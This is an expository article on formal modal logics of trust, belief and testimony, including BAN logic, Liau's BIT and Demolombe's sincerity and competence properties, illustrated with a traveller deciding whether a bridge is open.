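# Modal Logics of Trust in Sources That May Lie

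## What a hearer must assume before believing a report

Modal logics of trust are formal systems for deciding when a hearer should believe a report, given that the source may be lying or wrong. They belong to epistemic logic, the part of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of epistemic logic began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and its foundational text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

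A modal operator is an expression, such as "necessarily" or "h believes that", which turns one sentence into another. Logics of trust need at least two, one for believing something and one for being told it, and many add a third for trust itself. The logician Dana Scott complained in 1970 that "concentration on a system with just one modal operator" was one of the biggest mistakes in modal logic, a remark that now opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic*. His complaint applies well to trust, because nearly everything of interest in these logics concerns how the operators interact.

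The hearer is h, and s and t are sources. B_h φ means that h believes φ, where φ can be any sentence. I_hs φ means that s has told h that φ. T_hs φ means that h trusts s on φ, though different systems interpret trust quite differently. ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

### Lies and mistakes

A traveller, h, has to cross a river and needs to know whether the bridge is open. Let p be the sentence "the bridge is open". One source, s, says that the bridge is closed (¬p), and another, t, says that it is open (p). The traveller cannot see the river from where they are all standing.

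We start with s, whose false report that the bridge is closed could be a lie or a mistake. The traveller hears the same sentence in both cases. Perhaps s watched carts cross the bridge this morning, but says it is closed because s's brother runs the ferry. Then s is lying, because s does not believe the report. Or perhaps s saw a barrier across the road last week and has not heard that the workmen took it away, in which case s believes the report but is wrong.

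So there is a gap between "s said that the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is closed", and it takes two assumptions to cross it. A source is sincere on φ if it says φ only when it believes φ. A source is competent on φ if it believes φ only when φ is true. With both in hand the argument runs:

1. s told h that the bridge is closed.
2. If s told h that, then s believes it (sincerity).
3. If s believes it, then it is true (competence).
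4. So the bridge is closed.

Without step 3, h learns only what s thinks, and h cannot learn even that without step 2, however well informed s is.

A simpler approach is to assume that s says the bridge is closed only when it is closed, for whatever reason. This property is called validity. Sincerity and competence together guarantee it, but a source can have it without them. Suppose s believes the bridge is open and says "closed" in order to deceive, but a flood carried the bridge away an hour ago. The report is true even though s is lying and mistaken. A hearer with a long record of s's reports and how they turned out might come to rely on validity directly, without any opinion about what s believes or intends. Without such a record, the hearer will usually have to consider s's motives and what s was in a position to see.

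Whether h comes to believe the report depends on whether h *believes* the assumptions. If s is sincere and competent but h does not know this, h still cannot conclude from the report that its content is true.

### Belief as truth in possible worlds

To make this precise, logicians model belief with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, as far as the sentences under discussion go. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true in each, and, for each person, a relation linking every world to the worlds that the person considers possible there. B_h φ is true at a world when φ is true in all the worlds that h considers possible from it. (Some later systems rank the worlds by plausibility and look only at the most plausible ones.)

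The usual axioms for belief are these four, with their traditional names:

- **K**, closure under consequence: if h believes φ → ψ and believes φ, then h believes ψ.
- **D**, consistency: h never believes a contradiction.
- **4**, positive introspection: if h believes φ, then h believes that h believes φ.
- **5**, negative introspection: if h does not believe φ, then h believes that h does not believe φ.

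Together these axioms make up the logic KD45. K holds in every model of this kind, while D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the relation between worlds. D requires that h always considers at least one world possible. Axioms 4 and 5 together require that in every world h considers possible, h would consider exactly the same worlds possible as h does now. The list leaves out the principle that what h believes is true, which holds for knowledge but not for belief, since a traveller can believe a lie.

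These are strong demands. K, with the related rule that h believes every logical truth, makes h "logically omniscient", meaning that h believes every consequence of h's beliefs, however remote, including theorems nobody has yet thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic describes negative introspection as quite controversial, though natural for the idealised reasoners of computer science and game theory. KD45 is still a very common choice for belief, and here it lets h carry out the bridge argument above by applying K twice. From B_h I_hs ¬p and B_h (I_hs ¬p → B_s ¬p), h gets B_h B_s ¬p. From that and B_h (B_s ¬p → ¬p), h gets B_h ¬p.

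Now take away the two assumptions. Three worlds are enough to show what happens.

| World | What s told h | The bridge | What s believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | closed | closed | closed |
| w2 | closed | open | open |
| w3 | closed | open | closed |

In w1 the report is honest and correct, in w2 it is a lie, and in w3 it is an honest mistake. Suppose that h considers all three possible, whichever of them is actual. In all three, s told h that the bridge is closed, so h believes that s said so. But the bridge is open in w2 and w3, so h does not believe that it is closed. The bridge is closed in w1, so h does not believe that it is open either.

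Assuming that s is sincere rules out w2, and assuming that s is competent rules out w3. h needs both assumptions to believe that the bridge is closed, because either one alone leaves a world in which it is open. The assumptions may also be wrong. If w2 is the actual world, an h who trusts s ends up with a false belief, which KD45 permits.

Suppose the second source, t, says in all three worlds that the bridge is open. If h assumes that t is also sincere and competent, h must rule out w1 as well. That leaves no worlds, which axiom D does not allow. So h must give up at least one of the four assumptions about the two sources' sincerity and competence. The axioms of belief don't determine which.

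### Operators that do not carry over to consequences

An operator that satisfies K and holds of every logical truth is called *normal*. Belief, as just defined, is normal, so if h believes that the bridge is closed and that the ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed, then h also believes that the ferry runs.

It is reasonable enough to treat an ideal reasoner's beliefs as closed under logical consequence, but much less clear that what a hearer is told should be closed in the same way. If s tells h that the bridge is closed, and that the ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed, then under a normal operator s has also told h that the ferry is running, along with every theorem of logic. Closure is a more serious problem for trust, because h may have good grounds for relying on s about one thing and none for relying on s about something that follows from it.

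Neighbourhood semantics, which Scott and Richard Montague introduced independently, drops the requirement. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The model has a list for each world of the propositions that the operator holds of there, instead of a relation between worlds. A proposition need not be on the list just because it follows from others that are.

A model from *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic* (Pacuit 2007) can be relabelled to describe the river example. In world a the bridge is open. In world b the bridge is closed and the ferry is running. In world c there is no way across. The proposition "the bridge is open" is the set {a}, and "there is some way across" is {a, b}. The conditional "if the bridge is open, there is some way across" is true in every world, so it is the full set {a, b, c}. Suppose that at world a, the list of propositions on which h trusts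 s contains only {a} and {a, b, c}. Then h trusts s on the bridge being open and on the conditional, but not on there being some way across. This attitude is sensible if s looks after the bridge, since a claim that there is some way across might depend on the ferry, which belongs to s's brother.

Pacuit also gives a numerical reason for wanting this freedom. If the operator means "has a probability above two thirds", then two independent claims with a probability of three quarters each meet the threshold, but their conjunction, with a probability of nine sixteenths, does not. Similarly, a hearer can trust a source on each of two claims because each is likely enough, even though their conjunction is not.

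The operator is still closed under equivalence. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so the operator holds of both or of neither. So h cannot trust s on "the bridge is open" while withholding trust on some convoluted equivalent, even if h would never recognise the equivalence. The operator becomes normal again if each list contains the overlap of all its members and every set that includes that overlap, because the neighbourhood model is then equivalent to an ordinary possible-worlds model.

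### Whether the hearer needs reasons

So far, h's belief has followed from the assumption that s is sincere and competent. Philosophers disagree about whether h needs grounds for that assumption. Reductionists, following David Hume, think so. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates it, a hearer is justified in believing a report only if the hearer has positive reasons to think it reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and there is no undefeated evidence against the report. Their main argument is that dropping this requirement would permit gullibility, since a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger whom the reader had no particular reason to doubt. But the requirement may be too hard to meet. Small children learn from their parents long before they could have checked their parents'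 record. And someone newly arrived in a foreign country, in a position close to that of the traveller at the river, seems justified in believing a passer-by's directions to the hotel while knowing almost nothing about the passer-by or how honest people in the area are.

Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say and loses it only when there is evidence that the report is false or unlikely to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes Reid's argument that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, whereas it is strongest in childhood. Critics object that this view makes hearers gullible, and some non-reductionists respond by requiring the hearer to stay alert for warning signs. One hybrid view holds that adults need positive reasons to believe a report and young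 children do not. In terms of the bridge, a reductionist requires h to infer sincerity and competence from h's other beliefs, while a non-reductionist lets h assume them and withdraw them if evidence counts against them. On either view, h is in difficulty once t has spoken, because the reports of s and t are evidence against each other.

### The jurisdiction rule

Computer scientists met a narrower version of the problem in the 1980s. Two machines on a network want to talk privately, and a server sends them a secret key to use. Each machine has to decide what to believe on the strength of messages that an intruder could have forged, or recorded earlier and sent again. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, gave rules for this reasoning, in a system now known as BAN logic after their initials. P and Q are any two parties, and X is a statement. Three of the rules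 form a chain:

1. If P believes that only P and Q hold a certain key, and P receives X encrypted with that key from someone else, then P may believe that Q once said X.
2. If P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody had sent it before the present exchange began, then P may believe that Q believes X.
3. If P believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, and believes that Q believes X, then P may believe X.

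The third is the jurisdiction rule. A source has jurisdiction over X if it is an authority on X that others should trust about it, as the machines trust the server to make good keys. For example, if the hearer h believes that the bridge keeper s has jurisdiction over whether the bridge is open, and that s believes it is closed, then h may believe it is closed. This is the competence step of the bridge argument, applied to one source and one subject.

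The second rule, which infers what Q believes from what Q said, tacitly assumes that Q is sincere. Its only condition is that the message is recent, because a party may have changed its mind since sending an old one. Burrows and colleagues assume outright that a party who says X believes X, and they state that they make no attempt to deal with untrustworthy parties. Their logic allows for hostile intruders on the line but not for a dishonest source.

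Abadi soon gave up the assumption of honesty. In *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, Abadi and Tuttle (1991) argue that it is unreasonable because some good protocols require a machine to pass on messages it has no view about. They also argue that honesty is not well defined in general, because whether a protocol counts as honest can depend on its environment. Their shorter replacement rule does not mention Q's beliefs and says that X is true if Q has jurisdiction over X and has recently said X.

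That defines authority as validity. *A semantics for BAN logic* instead defines it as competence, so that Q has jurisdiction over X if Q is right whenever Q believes X. The choice matters if sources may lie, because on the competence reading a bridge keeper who knows the state of the bridge perfectly but lies about it still has jurisdiction, and h must separately assume sincerity before believing the report. On Abadi and Tuttle's reading, the lying keeper has no jurisdiction. This removes the general assumption that everyone is honest, but h must now be sure of more before crediting s with authority, and h cannot tell from the axioms whether s has it.

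## Liau's logic of belief, information and trust

In the logics for computer networks, authority is a property of the source, and the hearer h can only be right or wrong about who has it. Churn-Jung Liau's logic BIT (for belief, information and trust) instead has a separate operator for h's trust. Trust is then an attitude of h, like belief, and h can trust a source that does not deserve it. Liau presented BIT at a conference in 2000 and then in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003).

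### The three operators

The belief operator, B_h φ, obeys KD45.

I_hs φ means that h has acquired the information φ from s. For each world, the model specifies which worlds are compatible with what s has told h there, and I_hs φ is true when φ is true in all of them. This makes the operator normal. There must always be at least one compatible world, so what s tells h is always consistent.

Because I_hs is a normal operator, even a silent source counts as having told h every theorem of logic. BIT also cannot represent a source that says "open" at breakfast and "closed" at noon, since no world is compatible with both. It makes more sense to read I_hs φ as the information h could extract from what s says than as a record of s's sentences.

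T_hs φ means that h trusts the judgement of s on the truth of φ. Here Liau used neighbourhood semantics. Each world has a list of propositions for h and s, and T_hs φ is true there if the proposition that φ expresses is on the list. The list can be any collection of propositions, provided it respects two axioms that connect it with h's beliefs (∧ means "and", ↔ means "if and only if"):

- **Central axiom**: (B_h I_hs φ ∧ T_hs φ) → B_h φ. If h believes that s told h φ, and h trusts s on φ, then h believes φ.
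- **Awareness of trust**: T_hs φ ↔ B_h T_hs φ. h trusts s on φ exactly when h believes that h does.

The rest of the system consists of the KD45 axioms for belief, K and D for information, and the usual rules, including one that makes trust closed under logical equivalence. *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015) reports that Liau proved the system's theorems are exactly the formulas true throughout every BIT model.

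The awareness axiom also covers missing trust. Suppose h does not trust s on φ. By the axiom, h does not believe that h trusts s on φ, and by negative introspection h believes that h lacks this belief. Since the axiom makes h's trust equivalent to h's belief in that trust, h believes that h does not trust s on φ. So in BIT nobody is mistaken about whom they trust. This is a strong idealisation, because people often discover that they were relying on someone only when that person lets them down.

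The central axiom uses B_h I_hs φ (h believes that s has told h that φ) as a premise, rather than I_hs φ (s has told h that φ), because h can mishear. If the wind drowns out what s says, h forms no belief from it. If h instead mistakes a stranger's shout for the voice of s, h may come to believe what the stranger said, even though s said nothing.

### The bridge with two worlds

Let c be a world in which the bridge is closed, and let o, the actual world, be one in which it is open. In both worlds s has told h that the bridge is closed, so c is the only world compatible with what s said. The proposition "the bridge is closed" is the set {c}.

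In the model, the central axiom becomes a condition on the list. The condition concerns the worlds compatible with what s told h in any of the worlds h considers possible. If a proposition on the list is true in all of these compatible worlds, it must also be true in every world h considers possible. Here the only compatible world is c. The table gives three combinations of belief and trust, each the same at both worlds.

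| Worlds h considers possible | Propositions on which h trusts s | Does h believe the bridge is closed? | Is this a BIT model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and o | none | no | yes |
| c and o | {c} | no | no |
| c only | {c} | yes | yes |

In the first row, h believes that s said "closed" but does not trust s on it, so the central axiom does not require h to believe it. The middle row breaks the condition because {c} is on the list and true in all the collected worlds, but false in o, which h still considers possible. In the last row, h considers only c possible, although the actual world is o. KD45 allows this. At o, h believes that s said the bridge is closed and trusts s on that, so h believes the bridge is closed, as the axiom requires. This belief is false. The example does not depend on what s believes, so s could be lying or honestly mistaken.

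### What follows from the central axiom

Now let t say that the bridge is open, and suppose h has heard both reports. In BIT h cannot trust s on "closed" and also trust t on "open":

1. h believes that s said ¬p and that t said p.
2. If h trusts s on ¬p, the central axiom gives B_h ¬p.
3. If h trusts t on p, the central axiom gives B_h p.
4. Axiom D does not allow both beliefs, so h lacks trust in at least one of the two sources.

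In BIT, h can trust s on "closed" and t on "open" before they speak, and the conflict arises only once h believes that both have made their reports. *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2018) is therefore slightly too strong in saying that BIT does not allow trust in two sources that contradict each other. The derivation is also less informative than the earlier argument about sincerity and competence, in which h had four assumptions to choose from and giving one up meant identifying what had gone wrong. Here h can conclude only that trust in at least one of the sources is missing, and does not learn whether either of them lied.

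Contraposing the central axiom gives a test of trust:

(B_h I_hs φ ∧ ¬B_h φ) → ¬T_hs φ

If h believes that s said φ but does not believe φ, then h does not trust s on φ. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, apply this to an investor who needs to know the interest rate and has found three financial web services of unknown quality. The investor already knows the euro-dollar exchange rate and asks each service for it. If a service gives a rate the investor does not believe, then the investor does not trust the service on that rate.

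Dastani and colleagues describe this as inferring distrust, but the conclusion is only an absence of trust. The investor need not expect the service's other reports to be false, or even think this one false, since someone who is unsure about a rate also doesn't believe it. The inference also establishes nothing about interest rates, which the investor wanted to know, or about the services that answered correctly. To derive more, Dastani and colleagues add axioms about questions and topics.

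A third consequence concerns mixed reports. Suppose s says that the bridge is closed and that nobody can wade across the river (q). Agent h waded across it last summer and so rejects q, but trusts s about the bridge.

1. h believes that s said ¬p ∧ q.
2. The information operator carries over to consequences, and ¬p follows from ¬p ∧ q. So h believes that s told h ¬p.
3. h trusts s on ¬p, so h believes ¬p.

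By the test above, h does not trust s on q, or on the whole conjunction, but h can still accept the trusted part. Dastani and colleagues point out that if h trusts s only on the conjunction, and s asserts just ¬p, then h cannot conclude ¬p. That can be reasonable, for instance if h trusts detailed accounts because they are harder to invent.

Step 2 relies on the generous notion of telling, which causes a problem. Suppose h trusts s on the claim that there is some way across, since s lives here, but not on the claim that the bridge is open. If s says only that the bridge is open, s has also told h that there is some way across, so h must believe it. But s's only support for this is a claim on which h does not trust s.

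### The financial adviser

Liau held that trust should not carry over to consequences. Leturc and Bonnet, who disagree, give the example of a company X that is worth investing in if its finances are excellent. Suppose a client trusts a financial adviser both on the company's finances and on this conditional. In Liau's view, it does not follow that the client trusts the adviser on whether the investment is worthwhile. The adviser might be very good at reading a balance sheet but also earn a commission on every sale.

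In BIT, a client who hears from the adviser that the finances are excellent, and that excellent finances make the investment worthwhile, also comes to believe that the investment is worthwhile, because belief is normal. The restriction matters when the adviser says only "invest", because the client then has no premises to reason from, just a recommendation from someone who will earn a commission. Leturc and Bonnet object that a rational source draws the consequences of its own claims, so trust should extend to those consequences.

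But in a logic with BIT's information operator, closing trust under consequence has a much worse result. Suppose h trusts s on "the bridge is closed" but not on "the ferry is running", because the ferry belongs to s's brother. A friend has already convinced h that the bridge is open. Then s says only that the ferry is running.

1. "The bridge is closed or the ferry is running" follows from what s said, so h believes that s has told h this as well.
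2. The same sentence follows from "the bridge is closed", on which h trusts s. If trust carried over to consequences, h would trust s on the longer sentence.
3. By the central axiom, h would believe that the bridge is closed or the ferry is running.
4. h believes that the bridge is open, so h would believe that the ferry is running.

So h would accept from s a report on which h does not trust s. The argument works for any other report as well as the one about the ferry. If h trusted s on even one claim that h believed false, h would believe everything s said. BIT blocks the argument at step 2.

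The neighbourhood semantics also lets h trust s on both φ and ¬φ. Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel (2014), in *Trust-based belief change*, defend this with the case of Bill, who trusts Mary's judgement that a stock will go up and also her judgement that it will not. This is reasonable because he trusts Mary on the question, whichever way she answers it. With a normal operator he would also have to trust her on the contradiction "it will go up and it will not", and hence on everything. In BIT he can trust her on each proposition without trusting her on their conjunction. Bill also avoids contradictory beliefs, because the information operator obeys axiom D and so Mary cannot have told him both.

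### Optional axioms

Liau considered several axioms that one can add to the basic system when the situation calls for them. Three of them are:

- **Symmetric trust**: T_hs φ → T_hs ¬φ.
- **Transferability**: B_h T_ts φ → T_hs φ.
- **Ideal environment**: I_hs φ ↔ B_h I_hs φ.

Symmetric trust makes Bill's attitude a rule. If h trusts s on one answer to a yes-or-no question, h also trusts s on the other. Leturc and Bonnet note that this suits a hearer who asks a question without knowing what the reply will be. Symmetry also means that if s says φ and h does not believe it, h can no longer trust s on ¬φ either.

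The symmetric trust axiom is a poor fit for sources that may lie, because a liar usually wants the hearer to believe a particular answer. The traveller might trust s when s says that the bridge is open, since that costs s's brother a fare, but not when s says that it is closed. Basic BIT can represent this attitude, but adding the axiom rules it out.

Transferability says that if h believes that t trusts s on φ, then h trusts s on φ. Together with the central axiom, this covers a simple kind of recommendation, which Dastani and colleagues mention as a case of a trusted third party. Suppose t tells h "I trust s on the bridge being closed", and h trusts t on that statement. By the central axiom, h believes that t trusts s on the bridge being closed, so by transferability h also trusts s on it.

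In this chain h trusts t only to report t's own attitude correctly. The axiom does not require t to be a good judge of sources, so h would come to share t's trust even if t were very gullible. Another problem arises when sources disagree. Suppose h has heard s say "closed" and t say "open", and that of two other travellers, one trusts s on "closed" and the other trusts t on "open". If h believed both facts about the travellers, h would have to trust both sources, and the central axiom would give h contradictory beliefs. Transferability therefore prevents h from recognising that the two travellers trust opposite sides. It is much too strong as a general rule, and needs at least the condition that h trusts the intermediary's judgement of sources.

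Under the ideal environment axiom, h believes that s has told h something exactly when s has done so, which excludes mishearing and forgery. The central axiom then simplifies to (I_hs φ ∧ T_hs φ) → B_h φ. Assuming reliable communication is often harmless for two people talking face to face, but on a network where an intruder can forge messages, it rules out the problem that BAN logic was meant to handle.

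### Cautious trust

So far h has moved from trust to belief without any opinion about whether s is sincere or competent. Liau also defined a more demanding attitude, cautious trust:

T^c_hs φ = B_h [(I_hs φ → B_s φ) ∧ (B_s φ → φ)]

In words, h believes that s is sincere and competent on φ. In *A formal reconstruction of the notions of belief, utterance and trust*, Piechowicz (2020) describes this as the recipient's belief that the speaker is honest and credible.

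Cautious trust satisfies the central axiom, and the proof uses only the logic of belief. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes each part, so if h cautiously trusts s on φ, then h believes both conditionals in the definition. If h also believes that s said φ, applying axiom K twice gives B_h φ, as in the original bridge argument.

Therefore, h can believe a report without trusting the source in the sense of the T operator. If h believes that s is sincere and competent on φ, h will believe s's report of φ even when φ is not on the list. BIT's trust and cautious trust are each sufficient for h to believe what s reports. An optional axiom, T_hs φ → T^c_hs φ, makes all trust cautious, but the basic system omits it.

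Without that axiom, trust has little to do with what the source believes. Pearce and Uridia show this with a model that works equally well with the two worlds c and o. At each world, h and s both consider only that world possible, and s has told h accurately whether the bridge is open. The list at both worlds contains {o}, "the bridge is open". This model satisfies all the conditions on BIT models. Yet at c, h trusts s on the bridge being open while believing that it is closed, that s believes it is closed, and that s has said so.

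Some of the strangeness goes away if trusting s means being ready to believe s if s says that the bridge is open. Leturc and Bonnet read Liau's operator this way and call it potential trust. Pearce and Uridia's stronger objection is that h can trust s on φ and believe that s has said φ without believing that s believes φ. Their model does not quite establish this, because at c the source has not said "open", but it does with one change, which is that s considers only c possible at world o. At o, h then trusts s on "open", believes that s said "open", and believes that the bridge is open, as the central axiom requires. But h also believes that s thinks the bridge is closed, so h believes the report while taking s to be lying.

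That combination is coherent. A lie can be true by accident, like the lie told after the flood had carried off the bridge, and h might be sure that this one is true. But it would be very odd to call this attitude trust in s, and Pearce and Uridia add axioms that connect trust with the source's beliefs.

Cautious trust has its own oddity, in that T^c_hs φ can hold without h having any confidence in s. In the first version of the model, h believes at c that s has not said, and does not believe, that the bridge is open. An "if … then" sentence with a false first part counts as true in this logic, so h believes both conditionals in the definition and therefore cautiously trusts s on "open". In the same way, h would cautiously trust a notorious liar on any claim that h is sure the liar has neither made nor believes. This does no harm as long as the liar says nothing about φ.

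### Where trust comes from

In BIT, h either trusts a source on a proposition or does not, so h cannot trust t a little more than s and side with t when they disagree. Lorini and colleagues later extended the system with degrees of trust.

BIT also describes only a single moment. Suppose h believes the bridge is open and trusts s on "closed", and then s says it is closed. Once h has taken in the report, h cannot keep both the old belief and the old trust. The axioms do not determine which one h gives up, and they cannot describe the change. For the same reason, no BIT formula expresses "h trusted s until s's lie came out", which refers to two moments.

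A recurring complaint in the literature is that BIT does not explain why h trusts anyone. Dastani and colleagues write that one could regard Liau's trust as a black box, since the logic specifies the consequences of trust but almost nothing about its origin. Piechowicz considers this the greatest disadvantage of the approach. Subject to the constraints above, a modeller can put any proposition on the list. For example, h might trust s on whether the bridge is open but not on whether it was open yesterday, even if nothing in h's beliefs explains the difference.

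Some later logics include a reason in the definition of trust. In *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2024), h trusts ψ on the basis of φ when h believes φ and believes that φ supports ψ, meaning that ψ holds in the most likely situations where φ does. The main example is a customer who can judge an Amazon seller's reliability by the seller's compliance with Amazon's rules, the seller's reviews, or both. In the river example, φ could be "the bridge keeper says the bridge is closed" and ψ "the bridge is closed".

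Further information can undo the support. The keeper's word may support the claim that the bridge is closed, but not when combined with the fact that the keeper's brother runs the ferry. This approach has a clear advantage over a bare list because it shows what h's trust depends on. However, the logic does not require h to have grounds for believing that φ supports ψ, so that belief may itself go unexplained.

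In *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, Pezlar (2026) requires trust in a computer program to begin with a verification. For example, nobody should trust satellite navigation that no one has ever tested. The account uses intuitionistic logic, in which knowing a claim means knowing that a verification of it exists. Someone who has verified φ may trust φ, but trusting φ does not provide a verification of it, so a program that people trust on good grounds can still fail. Unlike Liau's trust, this kind extends to the consequences and conjunctions of trusted claims.

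Pezlar adopts that closure because people need to build new trusted programs on top of old ones. This is a good reason for programs, where one trusts the claim that a program does its job, and the operator includes neither a hearer nor a source. It does not resolve the worry about the financial adviser, whose interests may differ from one claim to the next. If one also adds Pezlar's optional principle that nobody trusts a contradiction, Bill can no longer trust Mary on both answers to his question.

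One possible defence of leaving trust unexplained is that real trust goes beyond what the hearer can establish. A traveller who had confirmed that s was honest and had just inspected the bridge would hardly need to trust s. Pezlar, who does require grounds for trust, makes the related point that we would not need trust if every verification were always available to us.

This is a good reason not to demand proof of sincerity and competence before h may trust s. It is a weaker reason to omit any account of the grounds for trust, because trust can go beyond the evidence and still depend on it. A non-reductionist about testimony could accept BIT largely unchanged and treat the list as the hearer's presumptive right to believe people. A reductionist would want h's trust to follow from h's other beliefs. Cautious trust does, but the reductionist must still ask why h believes that s is sincere and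 competent.

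## Separating trust in sincerity from trust in competence

Liau's basic logic, BIT, has a single trust operator for each hearer and source, so it cannot separate two reasons for doubting a report. One traveller might think that s is honest but short-sighted, while another might think that s sees well but lies. BIT represents both travellers only as lacking trust in s.

Robert Demolombe (2001), in *To Trust Information Sources*, treated trust as the belief that another agent has a given property, so the meaning of trust depends on the property. On this approach, trust needs no operator of its own because it is one of the trusting agent's beliefs.

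### Six properties of a source

Demolombe's properties connect three facts: s has told h φ, s believes φ, and φ is true. In *Arguing about Trust in Information Sources*, Amgoud and Demolombe (2014) write each property as an "if … then" sentence from one of these facts to another. In the table, φ is "the bridge is closed".

| Property of s | Formula | In the river example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | I_hs φ → B_s φ | If s tells h that the bridge is closed, s believes it. |
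| Competence | B_s φ → φ | If s believes that the bridge is closed, it is. |
| Validity | I_hs φ → φ | If s tells h that the bridge is closed, it is. |
| Cooperativity | B_s φ → I_hs φ | If s believes that the bridge is closed, s tells h. |
| Vigilance | φ → B_s φ | If the bridge is closed, s believes that it is. |
| Completeness | φ → I_hs φ | If the bridge is closed, s tells h. |

Trusting s's sincerity on φ means that h believes the first formula, B_h (I_hs φ → B_s φ), and the other five kinds of trust are defined the same way. Liau's cautious trust is trust in both sincerity and competence. Each kind of trust concerns one proposition at a time. A patient can trust a doctor's competence on one diagnosis and not on another, or trust the doctor's competence but not their sincerity. In Amgoud and Demolombe's example, a patient hears "you do not have cancer" and does not believe it, because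 the doctor may be trying to spare the patient bad news.

Here, unlike in BIT, a source that tells h something does not also tell h everything that follows from it. For example, s can say that the bridge is open without telling h that there is some way across. A source can also say both φ and ¬φ, which BIT's information operator rules out.

When the consequent of one of these conditionals is the antecedent of another, the two together imply a third. Sincerity and competence imply validity, as before, and vigilance and cooperativity imply completeness. Since belief is closed under consequence, the same holds for h's trust, so anyone who trusts s's sincerity and competence on φ also trusts s's validity on φ.

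The reverse fails, as the lie told after the flood shows. The report was true, so it is consistent with s's validity on "closed", but s was not sincere. The lie was true only because s had missed the flood. If s were both valid and vigilant, then whenever s said "closed", the bridge would be closed, s would have noticed, and s would therefore be sincere.

A source can also be valid without being sincere, even when it intends no deceit. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, describe a doctor who passes on a diagnosis made by a trusted assistant. The patient can believe the diagnosis without concluding that the doctor believes it. Perrussel, Lorini and Thévenin, in *From Signed Information to Belief in Multi-Agent Systems*, build a logic around this possibility, recording that a source has "signed" a statement without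 assuming that the source believes it.

### What a lie costs and what a mistake costs

Once the properties are separate, h can respond differently to a lie and to an error. Amgoud and Demolombe model this with a system of arguments. The hearer starts with possibly conflicting beliefs about the world and about sources, and builds arguments from them. The hearer then looks for sets of arguments that attack every argument outside the set but none inside it, and accepts a conclusion only if every such set supports it.

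Suppose h trusts s's sincerity about the weather but has caught s claiming, without believing it, that people pay few taxes. The two beliefs are logically compatible, since a person can lie about taxes and be honest about the weather. But one of the system's rules allows evidence of a lie on one subject to attack trust in the same source's sincerity on any other, so h stops trusting s's sincerity about the weather. Each of the other properties has a matching rule. A false belief held by s counts against s's competence but not s's sincerity.

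It is harsh to let one lie end trust in a source's sincerity on every subject. The longer version of the system softens this by giving arguments different strengths. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise, and when a weaker argument attacks a stronger one, the system reverses the attack. A weak suspicion that s lied about taxes would therefore not defeat well-grounded trust in what s says about the weather.

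Another of their examples can be adapted to the river case. Suppose h believes that the bridge is open, hears s say that it is closed, and trusts both the sincerity and the validity of s. To restore consistency, h can give up the belief that the bridge is open, the belief that s said it is closed, or the trust in s's validity. All three options preserve h's trust in s's sincerity, so h keeps that trust but suspends judgement about the bridge.

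### What silence tells the hearer

If a source is complete, h can learn from its silence. In Amgoud and Demolombe's example, a caretaker warns the residents of a block of flats whenever the lift is out of order. Residents who trust the caretaker's completeness and have had no warning infer that the lift is working. At the river, let t be a bridge keeper who warns travellers whenever the bridge is closed.

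1. h believes that if the bridge is closed, t tells h so.
2. t has not told h so, and h is aware of this.
3. So h believes that the bridge is not closed.

If h trusts only t's cooperativity, h can infer from t's silence only that t does not believe the bridge is closed, since t may not have looked. If h also trusts t's vigilance, h can conclude that the bridge is not closed.

Step 2 depends on the longer paper's strong assumption that h always notices being told something and always notices not being told it. Given that h's beliefs are consistent, this is equivalent to Liau's ideal environment axiom. The assumption fails if, for example, t sends a boy to warn h that a bridge is closed and the boy gets lost. h may then wrongly believe that the bridge is open.

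A source can also mislead h without lying, by staying silent. Suppose s knows that the bridge is closed, says nothing, and watches h set off towards it. By the definition, s is sincere, because s has said nothing that s does not believe, but s is not cooperative. A hearer who has established only that a source is sincere is not protected against being misled in this way.

### Chains of informants

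Often s has not seen the bridge either, and is passing on what t said. If h trusts s and s trusts t, it does not follow that h should trust t. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe in *Transitivity in Trust* that the transitivity of trust is more complicated than people often assume. Under Demolombe's definitions, transitivity fails because s's trust in t is only a belief of s, which may be false. Even if h knows about this belief, h need not share it.

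Truth can still pass along a chain if h has the right kinds of trust. Demolombe (2024), in *Confiance dans l'information transmise par une séquence d'agents*, distinguishes cases according to which of the informants h knows. The six properties yield a sufficient condition for each:

- If h knows only s, who made the report directly to h, then h must trust s's validity on φ itself. Where s got the information does not matter.
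- If h knows everyone in the chain, s can say "t told me that the bridge is closed". If h trusts s's validity on that statement, and t's validity on the bridge being closed, then h can believe that it is closed.
- If h knows only a referee, the referee can vouch for the others by telling h that they are valid on the relevant statements. If h trusts the referee's validity on those claims, h comes to trust the informants, and the argument proceeds as before.

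When h knows the whole chain, what s thinks of t doesn't matter. Even if s considers t a liar, s can report t's words accurately, and h can believe them because h knows that t isn't a liar. The referee's opinion of the informants does matter, and h has to trust the referee as a judge of sources. BIT's transferability axiom lacks this condition.

A hearer can also learn from silence through a chain of sources, but this requires different assumptions about those sources. For h to infer from silence that the bridge is open, t must tell s whenever it is closed, and s must pass on every such warning. The inference fails if either one forgets to report a closure, even if neither ever says anything false.

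### Trusting a source that will not speak

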